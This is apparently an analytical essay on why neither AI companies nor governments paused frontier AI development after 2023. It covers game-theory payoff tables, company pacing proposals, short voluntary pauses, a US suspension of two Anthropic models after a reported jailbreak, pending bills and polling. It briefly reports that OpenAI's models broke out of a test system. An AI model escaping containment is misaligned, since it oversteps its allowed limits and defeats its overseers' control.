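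In a simple model, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race, and a higher payoff is better. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing, because it can win B's customers, investors and staff. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

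This explains how a company could sincerely want a pause and still refuse to start one, but it does not show that the companies had these preferences in 2023. LeCun, for example, thought the danger was imaginary and a pause would be harmful. A company that shares his view would rather have every company race than every company pause, so it faces no dilemma.

The table also treats the set of competitors as fixed, which understates their part in creating the race. Each new entrant gave the others another reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start their own company, and Musk entered the race in the month of the letter.

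### What would change the result

Suppose the companies agree to pause and a regulator fines any company that races. If the regulator catches cheats with probability d and the fine is F units, a cheat loses d × F on average. In the table, racing is worth 1 unit more than pausing whatever the rival does, so pausing becomes the better choice once d × F exceeds 1. A regulator that catches half of all cheats would need a fine of more than 2 units. One that catches only a tenth would need a fine of more than 10, which is over twice the largest payoff in the table and might be more than a company could pay.

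**Verification.** Checking can help even without fines, because it lets each company stop only for as long as the other does. Suppose the payoffs arrive every month and the companies agree to pause for six months. A company that keeps its word gets 6 × 3 = 18 units. One that cheats from the start gets 4 a month until its rival catches it after k months, and then 1 a month as both race, for a total of

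4k + (6 − k) = 6 + 3k.

That is more than 18 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than four months. In practice inspectors would have to find it sooner, because a company with enough chips could finish a training run like GPT-4's in two months. Cheating near the end of a pause is harder to deter because a company that is caught has little of the pause left to lose. This is a reason to end a pause when companies have met some condition rather than on a date known in advance.

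Now suppose both companies believe that racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even if only one of them races, and that a catastrophe would give each a payoff of −100. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4. Calculating the other payoffs the same way gives this table.

| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −10, B gets −6.4 |
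| **Company A races** | A gets −6.4, B gets −10 | A gets −9.1, B gets −9.1 |

A company that expects its rival to pause should now pause too, since 3 is far better than −6.4. But a company that expects its rival to race should still race, because it faces the danger either way and racing at least brings in revenue. So fear alone doesn't end the race, but it does turn the problem into one of trust. That is easier to solve, because neither company would want to cheat on a pause it believed the other was keeping. Racing would gain a company nothing, whatever its rival did, only if both were certain that a race would kill them.

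Fear of a catastrophe can also give a company more reason to stay in the race. If the company thinks it is more careful than its rival, it may believe that dropping out would raise the risk, since the careless rival would then set the standard.

In September 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, published *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its maker would pause and tell the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had suitable precautions. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. Competition law is one obstacle, because regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel.

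### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Altman signed a different public warning, the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

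Wanting more nuance can't explain why Altman changed his mind. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the new statement, at 22 words, was hardly more nuanced. The important difference was that it asked nobody to do anything in particular, so an executive could sign it without delaying a product or trusting a competitor, and still argue for whatever rules his company preferred.

Some critics saw the company leaders' signatures on the extinction statement as criti-hype, or criticism that exaggerates a technology's power. But the signers may also have believed what they signed, and Anthropic's 2023 policy suggests that at least one company took the danger seriously enough to make a commitment. The statement helped meet one condition for escaping a race, because each leader now knew that the others had publicly called extinction a real danger. It didn't provide for verification or penalties, and the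 companies kept racing.

### Conditional offers in 2026

Tegmark's account rested on private conversations, but by 2026 company leaders were saying similar things in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace", and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis replied, "I think so." Both men insisted that they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei said an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

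A month later, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise.

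The new policy says when Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, and the conditions match the payoff table closely:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
- **All serious competitors have strong safety measures.** It will delay until it matches them.
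- **A close competitor has weak measures.** It makes no promise to delay.

The last case is the one in which a pause costs the most and a race is probably the most dangerous.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, described how the company's models were speeding up their own development and argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier work. Anthropic's condition, according to Fortune (2026), was that several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms. Someone would also have to settle what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. Anthropic thought a company that stopped alone would mostly "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*).

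A company that offers to stop if everyone else does doesn't have to do anything until the others agree. It can look responsible and be fairly sure that nobody will ask it to stop. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public less than a week earlier. Such statements fit the race explanation but are weak evidence for it, and actions that put a company at some disadvantage are better evidence.

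### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

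Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories soon after publication. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. This was a large change from 2023, when nobody from OpenAI signed the pause letter. A count that evening, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

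Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign because the request was narrow. They did not have to agree that it was time to slow down, or even say what they were afraid of. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request was for the verification and agreements that, judging by the payoff table, seem to be missing. A company could also support it without changing its plans for the year.

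### OpenAI's two weeks

OpenAI's August 2026 pause is the main exception to the claim that no company stopped. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its systems. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs and product work continued, and called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

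One reason for the pause was the break-in at Hugging Face. The other was that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking ability, a level at which the company's rules required stronger safeguards before development continued. OpenAI said the work had caused great cost and delays, and that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

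A company whose models are escaping from its test systems has its own reasons to pause, since it may be liable for the damage and could lose control of its network. The simplest payoff table, in which no company would ever pause, leaves these reasons out. OpenAI paused partly to repair its own security. The pause was also short. The company released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing that its largest planned run was on hold, and Semafor described the company as trying to regain the initiative in the race. The episode shows that a leading company can stop part of its training for a few weeks and stay in business, but it provides little evidence about whether one could stop for six months.

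### From pausing to pacing

Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not want companies to halt training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

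1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake them.

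Anthropic said it would adopt the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. This is one of the more convincing signs that the two companies want an agreement, because evaluators inside a laboratory would make it much harder to cheat on one. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would leave the most capable models inside the laboratories, where they could still help build their successors.

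On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or using advanced models, admit evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block models it judged unsafe. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), citing the essay, reported that Anthropic already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

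The waiting period is much narrower than the pause the institute requested in 2023. A company could still train other models. It would only hold off on using its newest model to build the next one, so that people have time to study the newest model first.

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The last two would count against a pause even if every country joined it. The race may explain why he thinks stopping is infeasible and why his company does not slow down as much as he would like, but it doesn't explain why he thinks stopping is undesirable.

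OpenAI's public position was vaguer at first. When it endorsed the employees' letter in July, it said only, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Pachocki went further in November, proposing limits based partly on perplexity. His proposal is closer to the institute's original idea than Amodei's plan is, because a company that reached a limit could not train past it until it had met a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. But the companies would first have to agree on the limits.

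Mowshowitz is more skeptical of the companies' account of themselves. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* discusses Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of staying at the frontier and setting an example that others copy. Amodei's evidence is that rivals become interested in a responsible practice when recruits say they chose Anthropic for it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but argues that a strong Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that a company in second place could set a good example too.

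Training continued throughout the autumn, although Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The two voluntary delays by companies in 2026 lasted two weeks and at least six weeks, compared with the minimum of six months that the institute had requested. Both were probably short enough for a leading laboratory to stay close to the frontier.

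## How governments responded

No government imposed the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. The Biden administration first responded publicly on 30 March 2023, at the White House briefing where people laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre said that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the letter's concerns, according to the White House transcript. She mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times but did not say whether the administration supported or opposed a pause.

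The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, lists five principles for automated systems, including data privacy and protection from discrimination. It had no legal force and set no limit on training. Fox News asked the National Security Council about the proposed moratorium and received no comment in more than 24 hours. Neither Senator Mike Rounds, a leader of the Senate's AI caucus, nor Senator Gary Peters proposed a halt. Rounds told Fox that AI should meet the same ethical and privacy standards as other activities, and Peters promised a series of hearings.

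### A halt in Italy and a complaint in Washington

On the day of the briefing, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people what data it collected, had no legal basis for gathering so much personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the order, including a clear privacy notice, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, about four weeks after closing it.

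The authority could act this fast because the EU's data protection regulation was already in force, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. But the order affected only people in Italy, and OpenAI kept developing its models. Even the complaint about training data led only to a right to object and did not end training.

On 30 March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so the group presented GPT-4 as a defective product that was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. By July the commission was investigating OpenAI, but it did not stop any releases.

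### Measures short of a pause

On 4 May 2023, five weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. The White House also announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. The agency could stop a company by refusing it a license, so the idea came closer to a moratorium than anything the White House had proposed. Congress did not act on it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried about a complete stop because the rest of the world would not pause.

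The table shows the main measures that governments adopted instead.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US voluntary commitments**, July 2023 | Seven American companies at first | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks | None |
| **China's rules on generative AI**, August 2023 | Companies offering services to the public in China | Control content; assess the security of some services and register their algorithms | None. Research not offered to the public is exempt |
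| **US executive order**, October 2023 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | None |
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate in identifying and managing risks | None |
| **EU AI Act**, in force from August 2024 | Developers offering models above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | None before a model goes on the market. The European Commission can then restrict or withdraw it |

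The American commitments used almost the same threshold as the pause letter. Several applied only to models more powerful than those already released, including GPT-4. The institute wanted companies not to train such models, while the White House asked companies to test them before selling them.

President Biden's executive order had legal force under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report a model if its training compute exceeded a threshold nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. Models trained mainly on biological data had a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster that size could have trained GPT-4 in about six days.

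Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before it had much effect. Four weeks later, Musk's company xAI announced Grok-3, the first model that public estimates put above the order's threshold.

In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist claims. They asked for a world summit and for rules on very powerful AI. The Act they helped to write covers GPT-4, which was trained with about twice the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly regulates products, so a company can train a model of any size and use it in its own laboratory, where AI would speed up the development of its successors.

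At Britain's summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, China and the United States were among the countries that signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. This was much closer to a conditional pause than the declaration was, but each company chose its own limits, and no government could punish a company for ignoring them.

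### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trump replaced Biden's order with a policy of removing obstacles to AI development. The American Action Forum notes that the federal testing body Biden had created continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In early June 2026, Trump signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models, but Roll Call (2026) reported that the reviews were voluntary.

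Within days, the same administration barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from two of the world's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

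The government acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen only a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

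On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The public had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Nolan reported that OpenAI delayed the full release and divided access into restricted tiers.

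The legal basis for the suspension was weak. The department relied on export law, a use that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. When someone abroad types a question, the model stays on its American server and only the answer leaves the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

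The government also had no published rule about what makes a model too dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possible tests. Under the first, officials could restrict a model only if it lets an enemy do something that other available models don't. Under the second, they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense depends on the first test. The second is easier to apply and closer to the pause letter's approach, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

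The episode shows that a government can switch off a leading model in an evening if the company is within its reach and obeys. It is much weaker evidence that a government could stop training, because the order did not forbid Anthropic to train its next model and did not affect other laboratories. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that officials are moving from asking whether a model should exist, which is the question the institute had wanted them to ask, to asking who may use it.

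Export law would also be a poor tool for stopping a training run. Rozenshtein thinks it applies most clearly to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Controlling the weights could keep foreign employees away from a new model. That would slow a laboratory down, but its American staff could keep working. A general halt to training would probably need a new law.

### Bills in Congress and Britain's proposed compact

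By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

- **The FRONTIER Act** has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check companies. The original version, from July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.
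- **The MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models even before internal use.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the institute wanted. Under the bill, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them. It could impose a pause by capping training compute at the level of existing models. It could also effectively ban AI research that runs without people. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the pace METR found at Anthropic.

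Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. In September they announced plans for a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human mental performance, or that could overthrow the government. Two House members had already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make a halt technically easier by requiring developers to keep a way of shutting down their most advanced systems, but would not require a halt.

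Trump opposes a slowdown. Two days after Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing, he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He later softened a little. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, he said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, however, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

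His administration suspended Anthropic's models because officials feared that foreigners would use them for hacking. A government can act on that fear without believing that AI might escape human control, so the administration's actions are less inconsistent than they look.

On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The compact would go further than the Bletchley Declaration if countries accept the checks, but the proposal includes no limit on training and no penalties for violations. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

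### Why no government ordered a halt

Lack of will was probably a bigger obstacle to a government-ordered pause than lack of legal power. Lack of power does explain the first weeks well, because in March 2023 no American law clearly allowed the president to stop a private company from training a model, and the EU had not yet passed its AI Act. But legislatures can create new powers, and they have had more than three years since then to do so. The suspension of Fable 5 also suggests that frightened officials will act on doubtful authority.

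Disagreement among experts gave politicians another reason to wait. Some experts, such as Yann LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan, opposed the pause letter. Their opposition probably mattered in 2023, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Disagreement matters less now, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace in September 2026 and Trump still refused.

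Rivalry with China is the best-supported explanation, at least for the United States, because politicians and executives have cited it openly. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued America could not risk slowing down in case China raced ahead. Trump gives the same reason. American policy also fits this explanation, since a government trying to slow its rival's AI had little reason to stop its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, aimed mainly at China.

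But competition with China can't fully explain the responses of Britain and the EU, which had no comparable lead to protect. Hopes for economic growth explain their responses better. On 29 March 2023, as news of the pause letter spread, the British government published a policy paper called "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. The same hope influenced the US government. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

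Companies tried to influence the rules. Vox reported that OpenAI lobbied the EU to weaken its AI regulation while publicly calling for regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI tended to ask for rules on future systems, which would not affect its existing products. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 81 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

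That poll measures public suspicion that companies influence policy, not how much influence they have. Lobbying may well have weakened particular laws, but there is little sign that it defeated a moratorium, because no major government had proposed one. The EU also kept special duties for the largest models in its final law. In June 2026, the American government shut down the main products of one of the country's largest AI companies over the company's objections, which would be surprising if companies simply controlled policy.

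### Public opinion

Most Americans have wanted slower AI development since at least the summer of 2023. In a YouGov poll reported by Vox, 72 percent preferred to slow AI down, 8 percent preferred to speed it up, and 82 percent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger regulation, commissioned the poll, and the results may partly reflect the answer options respondents were given.

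Pollsters with no such position have since found similar majorities. Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports what people think of the government's record, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The table also includes a newer poll by the AI Policy Institute think tank, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

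| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, for the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll | 1,001 Americans | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72 percent slow down, 8 percent speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80 percent carefully, 20 percent rapidly |
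| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off switch? | 86 percent yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026 | 1,320 adults | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65 percent too little |
| Los Angeles Times, for the AP-NORC poll of autumn 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64 percent too fast, 27 percent about right, 8 percent too slow |

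None of these questions was about a moratorium. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,051 adults, people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A politician could therefore oppose a pause and still claim to agree with most voters.

People also want a slowdown for different reasons. In an autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described by The Pulse of NH, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Someone worried about jobs may prefer help for workers to a limit on AI training.

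Voters also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither could expect to gain many votes from the issue. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, whose party controlled the White House and Congress.

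Congress is slow even when members of both parties cooperate. The proposal that led to the FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page draft in June 2026. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None had reached a full House vote by mid-September. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, which gave people who wanted strict regulation a reason to oppose it. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the bills' chances, but Trump could still veto them.
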